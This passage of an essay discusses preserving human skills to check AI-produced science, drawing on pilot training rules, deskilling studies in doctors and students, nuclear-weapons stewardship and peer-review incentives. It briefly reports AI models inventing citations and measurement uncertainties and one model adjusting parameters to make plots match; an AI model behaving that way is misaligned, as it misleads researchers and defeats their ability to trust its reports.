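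An older rule on routine practice, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, requires pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, though a simulator counts. A pilot who lapses must make three more in front of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres before signing off. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes a similar binding rule of three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days, and the pilot must be the one flying. Pilots also take regular proficiency checks, which are valid for six months under the British version of the European rule, UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*.

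None of these rules sets how much of an ordinary flight a pilot should fly by hand; regulators only give advice on that. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to hand-fly when the workload is low. This safety alert came out six months before the Asiana crash. After the crash, US accident investigators recommended that Asiana allow more hand-flying on normal flights as well as in training. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further and encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically.

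The current US guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats that advice but is not legally binding. The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious and wants a careful assessment before pilots practise manual flying with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) describes airline policies that range from full automation at all times, except take-off and landing, to disconnecting it whenever possible. EASA does not think the problem justifies a binding directive.

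Advice is also hard to monitor. In October 2020, more than three years after the second alert, the FAA announced a survey to find out how airlines had used it.

### Which skills fade

Practice at landing may not preserve the skills a pilot needs most in an emergency. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece.

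The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, with the autopilot and computer steering guidance switched off, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions. They missed 7 of 48 speed targets, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. Yet only two said they ever practised without these aids.

Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the route and the next step. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers were looking for.

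The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments, after secretly turning off the system that warns of such faults. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but the five who didn't compare it with the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. When every speed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

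These pilots could tell that something was wrong but often couldn't work out what. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight without the computers is "flat-out intellectual work". Checking a scientific result is mostly intellectual work too, so scientists may lose that skill faster than pilots lose the ability to land a plane.

The study has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show that they were once better. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that partly fills this gap. People learned to fly on instruments and were tested again after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and ability to do calculations had deteriorated significantly.

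Pilots who reported that their minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors, which suggests that supervising a machine preserves a skill only in people who closely follow what the machine does. The seven pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others with the faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures, so pilots learn the answers to those.

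### Doctors who used AI

There is much less research on AI and deskilling, the loss of a skill by people who once had it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors get worse at working alone after using AI.

In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

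If AI caused the whole drop, about six patients in every hundred went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software or avoid it. Different patients or a seasonal change could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raises similar doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload is one possible cause, since the centres performed about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

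A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps more often while using AI, but the improvement did not clearly last.

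These results conflict less than they appear to, because a loss of skill smaller than the Polish study reported would fit both. After using AI, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to miss.

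So using AI plausibly makes experts somewhat worse at working without it, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and a few months of data can't show what ten years of use would do. Nobody has made a comparable before-and-after measurement of scientists who check results. A reserve should therefore test its members from the start to measure how fast their skills fade.

### Stars, warheads and Fogbank

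Some organisations have already had to recover a skill or maintain one they could not use. In 2006 the US Navy ended its fleet training in celestial navigation, which works out a ship's position from the measured heights of the Sun and stars. Satellite navigation (GPS) had made the method seem obsolete, but officers then began to worry that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The Navy restored the training for ship navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy brought back a few hours of it in 2015.

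That recovery was fairly easy because the textbooks still existed, governments still published the annual tables of star positions, and merchant officers had kept learning the method, as international rules required. The Navy could also accept modest accuracy. A good star sighting is accurate to a mile or two, compared with a few metres for GPS, but that is enough to show that a GPS reading is badly wrong.

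The makers of American nuclear warheads had a harder time with Fogbank, a secret material that a plant in Tennessee made until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads that used it, the plant had closed, few records remained and almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material had problems. They eventually found that their cleaner process removed an essential impurity in one of the original ingredients. The original workers had apparently never known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them before they retired would not have saved this knowledge, although continuing to make small batches might have.

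Warhead designers are the closest precedent for an expert reserve in science. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, after more than 1,000 of them, so designers could no longer find out whether their judgement was right by setting off a bomb. The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which keeps designers working by other means:

- They use new computer models to reproduce the results of old tests.
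- They run experiments on parts of the problem, with powerful lasers or with plutonium that never reaches a nuclear chain reaction.
- The laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work.
- Every year the laboratory directors report whether any warhead needs a test.

Since 2016, a separate programme has had designers work on new concepts, because refurbishing old warheads doesn't exercise every design skill. Research for this effort costs roughly $3 billion a year. Few scientific fields could justify spending that much, but reproducing old results with new tools would cost most fields very little.

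### Reserves that science has tried

Nuclear forensics, the work of tracing where smuggled uranium or plutonium came from, has its own small reserve of experts. The field depends on radiochemists, and American universities were training very few, so in 2008 the US government started a programme that aimed to bring in 35 new PhD scientists within ten years. An international working group tests the laboratories by sending each the same unidentified material and having them report their findings after 24 hours, one week and two months.

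Taxonomy, the classification of living things, had a similar shortage of trained people. In the 1990s, the US National Science Foundation began paying the few experts on neglected groups of organisms to train successors. The grants produced new specialists but no permanent posts, so whether the skill survived still depended on universities hiring them.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable plan for AI-produced science, with a list of skills, a schedule of tests and a budget. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence comes closest by asking companies to pay people to understand their models' proofs. OpenAI's shepherds were in effect a temporary reserve. The company recruited them after it had the results, from among specialists that universities had trained and paid for.

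### Four design choices

A science reserve would have to settle the same questions that these programmes have answered in different ways.

| | Airline pilots | US warhead designers | Nuclear forensics laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Flying by hand and handling failures | Predicting how a warhead behaves | Tracing nuclear material |
| Frequency of practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days; simulator every 24 months | All year, with an annual assessment | Shared exercises every few years |
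| Who tests | Check pilots, who often work for the airline | The rival laboratory | Other laboratories analysing the same sample |
| Who pays | The airline | The government | Governments |

A skill belongs in the reserve if a machine's mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed and people would need years to relearn it. Reading an X-ray pattern well enough to recognise disorder meets both conditions, since the A-Lab's software missed the disorder and experienced chemists had to point it out. Long multiplication meets neither condition, and celestial navigation probably meets only the first, because a motivated officer can learn it from a book in a few weeks.

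MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that some soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never do for real. The FAA advises airlines against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A science reserve would at first have no evidence on how often its members should practise, but it could collect some. It might randomly assign half its members to practise every three months and the other half once a year, then compare their scores after two years.

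The practice also has to vary. The FAA says many of the exercises that pilots must fly by hand are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure true skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Members of a science reserve could receive unfamiliar results, some sound and some with planted faults, and work on them without AI.

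The organisers should not let members set their own tests, and they should be careful about judging individuals by their scores. If good checkers catch 80% of faults on average and each sees ten planted ones a year, about one in eight will catch six or fewer by chance, so it would be unfair to dismiss people for such a score. The group's average is more reliable. Since 200 checkers would see 2,000 planted faults between them, the organisers could be confident that a fall in the average from 80% to 75% was a real decline.

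Public funders or charities would probably have to pay for the reserve. Airlines pay to keep pilots in practice because the law makes every competitor do the same, but no such law covers scientists. AI companies could contribute if they had no say over who joins the reserve or what it examines. The practice can also produce useful work. Paid replication keeps laboratory skills in use while testing real findings, and members who read proofs or analyses could practise on random samples of AI results.

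Practising on real cases can put people at risk, though. If AI helps doctors find more growths, a colonoscopy without it may be worse for the patient, just as flying by hand may be riskier for passengers. Pilots can do some of their practice in simulators, and most scientists can do some of theirs on archived data, where a mistake harms nobody.

### How large a reserve would have to be

Suppose a country wants five practised checkers in each of 40 specialities, and 8% of them retire or move to other work every year. If a replacement takes six years to train, then

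$$40 \times 5 = 200 \text{ checkers}$$

$$200 \times 0.08 = 16 \text{ replacements a year}$$

$$16 \times 6 = 96 \text{ people in training}$$

The reserve therefore needs about one trainee for every two checkers, and more if some trainees leave. If a quarter drop out, halfway through on average, about 21 people must start each year and about 112 will be in training at any time.

The cost would be moderate. If each checker spends one day a week on the reserve and a full-time specialist costs $200,000 a year, the checkers would cost $8 million a year. The 112 trainees would cost another $6.7 million at $60,000 each, although they would also do ordinary research. The total of nearly $15 million a year is about what the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced for their whole effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI.

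Average departures understate the risk, because people don't leave evenly. If a speciality has five checkers, each with an 8% chance of leaving in a given year, it has about a 5% chance of losing at least two that year. Across 40 specialities, this will happen about twice a year. A speciality left with three checkers may have trouble finding two who have no connection with whoever produced a result. A new recruit takes six years to train, so training has to start before anyone announces that they are leaving. Teaching each checker a neighbouring speciality would provide some cover more cheaply.

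Five people also can't keep up with a sudden large release of results. The referees in the First Proof experiment needed about a day and a half for each short answer. If a company released 300 such proofs in one speciality, checking them all would take 450 days of work, or 90 days for each of the five checkers. At one day a week, they would finish in about two years if nobody released anything else in that time. A random sample of 60 proofs would take them about four months. The reserve can therefore estimate how reliable a large release is, but it can't certify every proof in it.

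### Results beyond anyone's skill

Checking science differs from flying a plane in some ways that help science and others that don't. A pilot may have seconds to act, whereas a checker can usually spend weeks on a problem, look things up and call a colleague, so some loss of fluency matters less in science.

However, pilots usually know when they have to take over. The Air France autopilot disconnected, and even in Casner's experiment the faulty instruments disagreed with the others. An AI-written paper with a mistake may look just like a sound one, so a checker has to decide where to look without any warning.

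A pilot who takes over also has a task that people have done before. Landing a jet by hand is difficult, but thousands of pilots can do it. No mathematician could read a 17-million-line proof, however much they practised. Chess has had results like this for years. Computers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can confirm that each move is legal, but they can't explain most of the moves.

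Practised experts are still useful in such cases because they can test parts of a result. Chess players can compare the computer's table with simple endings that they understand completely. Mathematicians can check the statement and definitions of a formal proof, try special cases whose answers they know, and study a shorter version when one appears. Warhead designers, who cannot calculate a nuclear explosion by hand, likewise routinely judge computer models by how well they match old tests and smaller experiments.

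That method can fail when people use a model outside the conditions in which they have tested it. Livermore's experts and computer models predicted that its laser would achieve fusion ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. The laboratory aimed to do this by 2012 and succeeded only in December 2022. Its designers were skilled, well funded and in constant practice, but their predictions were wrong until experiments corrected them.

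A reserve for science should therefore be free to report that it can't check a result. Pilots can't refuse to land, but a scientific checker can report that nobody can assess an AI system's reasons for choosing a drug dose. A medical regulator could then require a larger trial, or restrict the drug to patients with no other treatment.

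## Training scientists to work without AI

Trainees in an expert reserve start without the skills the reserve exists to maintain. Regular practice can slow the loss of skill in pilots and doctors, but students who hand their work to AI from the first week may never learn to do it themselves.

The skills that a checker needs are fairly ordinary. Suppose an AI-written paper reports that a 5-millilitre tube held $10^{13}$ bacteria. A typical bacterium has a volume of about $10^{-12}$ millilitres, so the cells alone would take up

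$$10^{13} \times 10^{-12} = 10 \text{ millilitres}$$

A biologist used to making rough estimates can reject a number in a minute, without seeing any data, if it implies twice the volume of the tube. To check a theorem, someone has to read the proof and rederive the doubtful step. Checking a laboratory result often takes someone who has run the assay and seen it go wrong. For software, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) puts debugging, reading code and understanding its concepts ahead of remembering syntax, which anyone can look up.

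### What learners can do once the AI is gone

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms. One group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

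Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that pupils' practice marks were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the pupils then worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The GPT Tutor group avoided most of that harm but kept none of its lead. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both groups were making much faster progress.

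Experienced adults can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15% (the paper reports 17%). The AI group was not significantly faster, and the widest gap was on debugging questions. The other programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so the company had no commercial interest in this result.

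The average scores within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant:

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
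| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions. Still, the last row suggests that having people check work with AI may be a poor way to train them as checkers.

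The University of Maryland wanted to offer an AI study assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it first (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors added the assistant to their courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students' recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

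These numbers are hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If those students accounted for the whole drop in grades, each would have lost about

$$0.37 / 0.15 \approx 2.5 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Despite its many students, the trial is weak evidence that AI harms learning. The loss it found would take an average student to the bottom 1%, yet about 40% of the users opened the assistant for only one session. The trial also had few instructors, so differences in teaching or marking could explain part of the gap.

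A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found gains in exam scores. The researchers encouraged instructors in applied subjects such as statistics to build their own AI aids, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. They then compared each class's scores on supervised, AI-free exams with those from earlier years. Across 7,200 students, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also run the Turkish experiment.

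The results probably differed because of what students had to do before they got an answer. Most instructors in the larger trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning first. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer, and about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Li and colleagues give more credit to the instructors' freedom to design their own tools, but their trial could not show which designs worked.

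Students in the comparison classes of both university trials could presumably still use ChatGPT at home. The gains therefore suggest that a well-designed tutor works better than whatever students do by themselves, but not necessarily better than a course without AI.

### From pupils to doctoral students

The programmers are a closer match for doctoral students than the pupils are, since both are adults who know the basics and need a new technique for a project. Those without AI averaged higher quiz scores at every level of experience, including seven years or more. But the programmers earned a flat fee, had instructions to work as fast as possible, and took the quiz straight afterwards, whereas a doctoral student has years to go back over a technique.

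The programmers used GPT-4o in a chat window, but a student can now hand a whole analysis to an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, because users no longer have to work out what to ask. The effect probably runs in the same direction for doctoral students, but nobody knows how large it is.

There is little evidence from researchers themselves. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 3,785 doctoral students who volunteered to take part. More than half used AI for their research daily or weekly. The largest group, 44%, were fairly comfortable with AI for following and summarising the literature but much less so for writing, data analysis or designing experiments. These attitudes don't show what the students can do without AI.

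*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Seven first-year doctoral students at the University of Arizona used AI models on original projects about galaxies in autumn 2025. All seven finished a draft paper, though none was ready to submit. About 20% of the time, the models gave false citations, links or summaries. When asked for the uncertainties of some measurements, one model often made them up by taking 10% of each value. In another project, a simulation gave physically impossible results, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini could identify the cause. The student eventually found that the models had mixed parameters from two papers when describing the Milky Way's gravity.

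These students all had strong backgrounds in physics, which must have helped them catch the errors. They advised being especially careful with AI outside one's own field, where its output is harder to judge. But the course had no comparison group, and nobody tested what the students had learned. AI models have also improved a great deal since.

### What programmes and funders require

Written rules mostly concern the thesis. *Our AI policy* (News For Wombats, 2026) reproduces a departmental policy that bars students from using AI to write any part of a thesis, compile its bibliography, make its figures or edit whole passages. Students may use tools that suggest changes to single sentences if they accept or reject each change and declare that they used them. The department disagreed about using chatbots for research and brainstorming, so its guidance on those uses is more cautious. The firmest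 rules therefore apply to writing, although students who will later check scientific work need practice at analysis more.

Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of geometers, advises students to keep their prompts and the answers in a notebook, disclose any mathematics that came from AI, and fully master every such result. It also calls for thesis defences to test this mastery and allow enough time to do so. Rivera, a mathematician who supervises PhD students at Purdue University, requires disclosure throughout the degree and strongly recommends limiting AI use in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026). Rivera also questions students on every argument they use, "down to first principles".

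How much a thesis defence can test depends on the country. British examiners question a candidate in private, often for two hours or more, and can demand changes. A Dutch defence is a public ceremony that lasts about an hour and takes place after the committee has approved the thesis, so the committee may discover only then that the candidate can't explain it.

Examinations without AI are simpler. Many American doctoral programmes already set qualifying exams and can hold them on paper in a supervised room at little extra cost. Undergraduate courses can also stop rewarding copied homework. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a probability course in which some students earned marks for weekly small-group tutorials instead of written homework. The others handed in graded homework as usual and were advised not to use AI. All the students sat the same in-class exams, and the tutorial students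 learned more.

In the experimental sciences, laboratory rotations partly serve the same purpose, though universities did not design them for it. First-year students in many American biomedical programmes spend a couple of months in each of several laboratories before choosing one. They learn assays from people who run them every day, and although AI can suggest a protocol, the students still have to carry it out themselves.

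Students can also repeat a published study. The psychologists Michael Frank and Rebecca Saxe argued in 2012 that methods courses should include such replications, partly because the field needs them. Replication suits AI-free training because a student whose result doesn't match the original has to work out who made the mistake.

Funders could make some of this a condition of training grants. NIH already requires at least eight hours of teaching in responsible research, and its institutional training grants must include a plan for teaching reproducible methods. No major funder seems to require trainees to spend time working without AI, or to show that they can. A modest condition would be one test a year taken without AI, with each programme reporting its average score.

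Universities are taking different approaches to AI. Several have promised everyone access to the latest AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026). The same outlet's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026) describes a standard meant to guarantee that graduates did their own work.

### Learning by hand or learning to audit

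Both sides of the dispute agree that scientists must be able to judge what AI produces, but they disagree about whether students should first learn to do the work themselves or learn to judge its output from the start.

Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026) argues for doing the work oneself before using AI, and illustrates this with two imaginary doctoral students. Alice spends a year on a project with a pencil and her own code, while Bob uses an AI agent for everything. Their weekly updates and papers look equally good, but only Alice could repeat the work without an agent. The essay also discusses the physicist Matthew Schwartz, who supervised Claude as it produced a publishable paper in two weeks. His decades of calculating by hand enabled him to catch the model adjusting parameters to make plots match.

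Schwartz's case is good evidence that experts catch errors, but it doesn't show that calculating by hand is the only way to become an expert. Alice and Bob don't show this either, because they are invented.

Supporters of teaching students to audit AI can point out that AI makes different mistakes from people. A student who has only worked by hand may not think to look for error bars that are always exactly 10%. One software-engineering researcher surveyed in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) wants students to learn to "critically evaluate, audit, and even design" AI tools. Auditing probably needs to be taught, since university students in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) thought that evaluating AI output was harder to improve at than other academic skills.

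People on this side sometimes compare AI to the calculator, which did not ruin mathematics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) questions the comparison because a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, while AI can write, review the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data. A doctorate consists mostly of learning to do those things.

Students can practise without AI on problems that were solved long ago, so AI-free training doesn't delay discoveries. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, makes a broader objection in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He argues that keeping AI away from open problems to preserve the human process of discovery is like cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value running the experiments. This is a strong argument against reserving open problems for humans, but it has little force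 against training on solved ones.

The few experiments that bear directly on the dispute offer some support to both sides. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 adults solved fraction problems, some with AI help that was later withdrawn. Those who lost the help did worse on the remaining problems and gave up more readily, after a session of about 13 minutes. The loss of persistence matters because someone who gives up easily would be a poor checker of research.

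*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a Berlin experiment in which 334 university students read two economics extracts. Some had an AI tutor throughout, others had it only after ten minutes of reading alone, and the rest had only the text. On an exam without AI, constant access raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while delayed access raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.13. Starting without AI therefore did not help, though a ten-minute delay is weak evidence about the effect of a first doctoral year without AI.

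This evidence makes it hard to justify a total ban on AI during training. It seems better for students to attempt each core technique alone, use AI afterwards for hints and explanations, and take their tests without it. Once they can do a simple version of an analysis themselves, they can start checking AI analyses that contain planted errors.

### A trial that could settle it

Most experiments so far randomise who may use AI and then observe how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which access raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the AI to explain concepts, but those people might have learned more anyway. A better trial would assign the type of training itself to new doctoral students:

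- **Open use.** Students use AI as they like, with no special teaching.
- **Unaided first.** Students learn the core techniques without AI for a year, then use it freely.
- **Auditing from the start.** Students use AI throughout and spend a few hours a week looking for planted errors in its work.

After one year and again after three, every student would check two sets of results from their own field, one without AI and one with it. Each set would contain both sound results and results with planted errors. The organisers would count the errors found and the sound results wrongly rejected, and record how much research each student had finished.

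If the unaided-first group caught more errors on both tests, the result would support Ergosphere's side. If the auditing group did as well as the unaided-first group without AI and better with it, universities should teach auditing from the start. If students allowed to use AI freely did as well as the other two groups, neither kind of special training would be worthwhile.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the gain in the 19-university trial, each group needs

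$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 174 \text{ students}$$

Students in one department share tools and advice, so the organisers should assign whole programmes to each group. Because students in the same programme tend to have similar outcomes, the trial then needs more students than if they were assigned individually. With ten students per programme and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, it needs almost twice as many, or about 1,000 students in 100 programmes. That is too many for any one university, but a funder the size of NIH could easily support it.

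Keeping the unaided group from using AI would be harder. In an early pilot of the programming experiment, 35% of the group told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin solved this with screen recordings, but it would be unreasonable to record a doctoral student's screen for a year. If a quarter of the unaided students cheated and gained nothing from their training, a true difference of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.23, and the trial would need nearly 80% more students. The programmes should therefore hold the unaided work in supervised sessions for a few hours a week and let students use whatever tools they like the rest of the time.

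## Competition and the pressure to check less

A university that makes its doctoral students work without AI for part of each week will probably publish fewer papers than a rival that doesn't. Replicating results and writing readable explanations have the same drawback. Whoever does the extra work loses research time immediately, while the benefit goes to everyone who later relies on the results.

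### A game with two institutions

Suppose two institutions must each decide whether to check their results carefully or quickly. The table gives what the first one earns, in units that combine money, prestige and new recruits. The second faces the same payoffs.

| | The other checks carefully | The other checks fast |
|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 3 | 1 |
| Check fast | 4 | 2 |

Each institution earns one unit more by checking fast, whatever the other does, so both check fast. They end up with 2 units each, although both would prefer 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

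If the payoff from fast checking falls by $c$, it becomes $4 - c$ against a careful rival and $2 - c$ against a fast one. Careful checking still earns 3 and 1, so it is the better choice in both cases whenever $c$ is above 1.

Groups that check too little can face penalties. A funder can refuse further grants to a group that hides its failed experiments. A retraction damages researchers' reputations, and a drug company may have to compensate patients harmed by a badly tested drug. If journals share a rule, a hasty group can be left with nowhere good to publish.

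The penalty is rarely certain, though. If someone catches only one hasty result in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 20 units to average more than 1. It also has to apply to both institutions. If a funder imposes a penalty of 1.5 on only the first, that institution checks carefully and earns 1 while its rival earns 4. The first institution earned 2 before the penalty, so it has a good reason to lobby against the rule.

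### How bad methods spread without anyone intending it

Few scientists calculate payoffs like these, but *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that competition can favor less careful research even when they don't. Its computer model has 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort between 1 and 100. Laboratories that put in more effort get fewer false positives but complete fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive.

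The table compares two such laboratories, both of which detect 80% of true effects. The first two rows come from the model, and the others follow by arithmetic.

| Over 100 time steps | Careful laboratory (effort 75) | Hasty laboratory (effort 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| True findings published | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 13.8 |

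The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as many papers, and more than two-thirds of them are wrong. It also publishes slightly more true findings, so a hiring committee that counted only true findings would still prefer it.

At each step in the model, an old laboratory closes. The laboratory with the most credit in a random sample of ten then founds a new one, which copies its methods with small random changes. Effort falls even though nobody cheats or decides to lower standards, because hasty laboratories leave more successors.

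Smaldino and McElreath then simulated conditions that strongly favored replication. Journals published every replication, each worth half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit its paper had earned. Effort still collapsed. When they forced half of all studies to be replications, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached the minimum.

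An average loss above 1 may not be enough when a system rewards only its top performers. In a simpler version of the model, with enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average, but a few hasty ones escaped detection by luck and scored highest. In the two-institution game, a 1% chance of losing 200 units is an average loss of 2. Yet 99 in 100 hasty institutions would lose nothing, and the system would pick its top performers from among them.

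The decline may not be inevitable. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models laboratories that can also spend effort on choosing better hypotheses. In this model, careful work could last, because laboratories that put in less effort picked worse hypotheses and had fewer positive results to publish. Decline was still possible, and the outcome depended on where a field started.

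In Stewart and Plotkin's model, standards collapsed when every laboratory got good hypotheses without effort, just as they did when the hypotheses were poor. An AI system that gives laboratories good ideas without effort on their part could have the same effect, since careless laboratories would get ideas as good as those of careful ones. The model leaves out much of real science, so this is only a possibility to watch for.

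### Verification-first peer review

Smaldino and McElreath wrote before AI could change how much checking costs. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start from that cost. They define verification pressure as

$$\Lambda = \frac{R \times C}{B}$$

where $R$ is the number of claims a journal or conference receives, $C$ is the cost of checking one decisively, and $B$ is the amount of checking its community can do. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 claims a year, each takes ten hours to check, and referees have 10,000 hours. The pressure is 1, and referees can check everything. If AI helps authors submit 4,000 claims, the pressure is 4 and referees can check only a quarter. They judge the rest by proxies, such as benchmark scores and polished writing.

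When referees check fewer papers, authors have less reason to do honest work. Suppose a first hour of honest work is worth 0.6 to an author, and an hour of polishing is worth 1 if nobody checks the paper and nothing if somebody does. If referees check half the papers, polishing is worth 0.5 on average, so some honest work is still worthwhile. If they check a quarter, polishing is worth 0.75, and an author who cares only about the score will spend all their time polishing.

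The scores may not reveal the change. You and colleagues give a formula for the correlation between a paper's score and its true quality:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1 - q)^2\, r}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of papers that referees check, and $r$ is the size of the error in proxy judgements relative to the real differences between papers. When $q$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 1, the correlation is still 0.8, so a conference can look healthy after its authors have lost the incentive to do honest work.

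The formula is a little too optimistic because it treats every paper as a quarter checked. The paper's stated assumption is that referees fully check a quarter of the papers and rely on proxies for the others. Under that assumption, the term $(1-q)$ should not be squared, and the correlation is about 0.76.

You et al. conclude that AI should check claims instead of imitating referees, because a program trained to predict human scores copies the shortcuts referees take when they are short of time. If a paper reports a 0.5-point improvement in image recognition, an imitating program comments on its novelty and a missing citation, while a verifying program reruns the experiment with several random starting points to see whether the improvement holds.

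One proposal is for conferences to first check whether each paper's main claims match its code, data or proofs, and to send only the papers that pass to referees. Conferences would then audit a few accepted papers at random and publish the findings.

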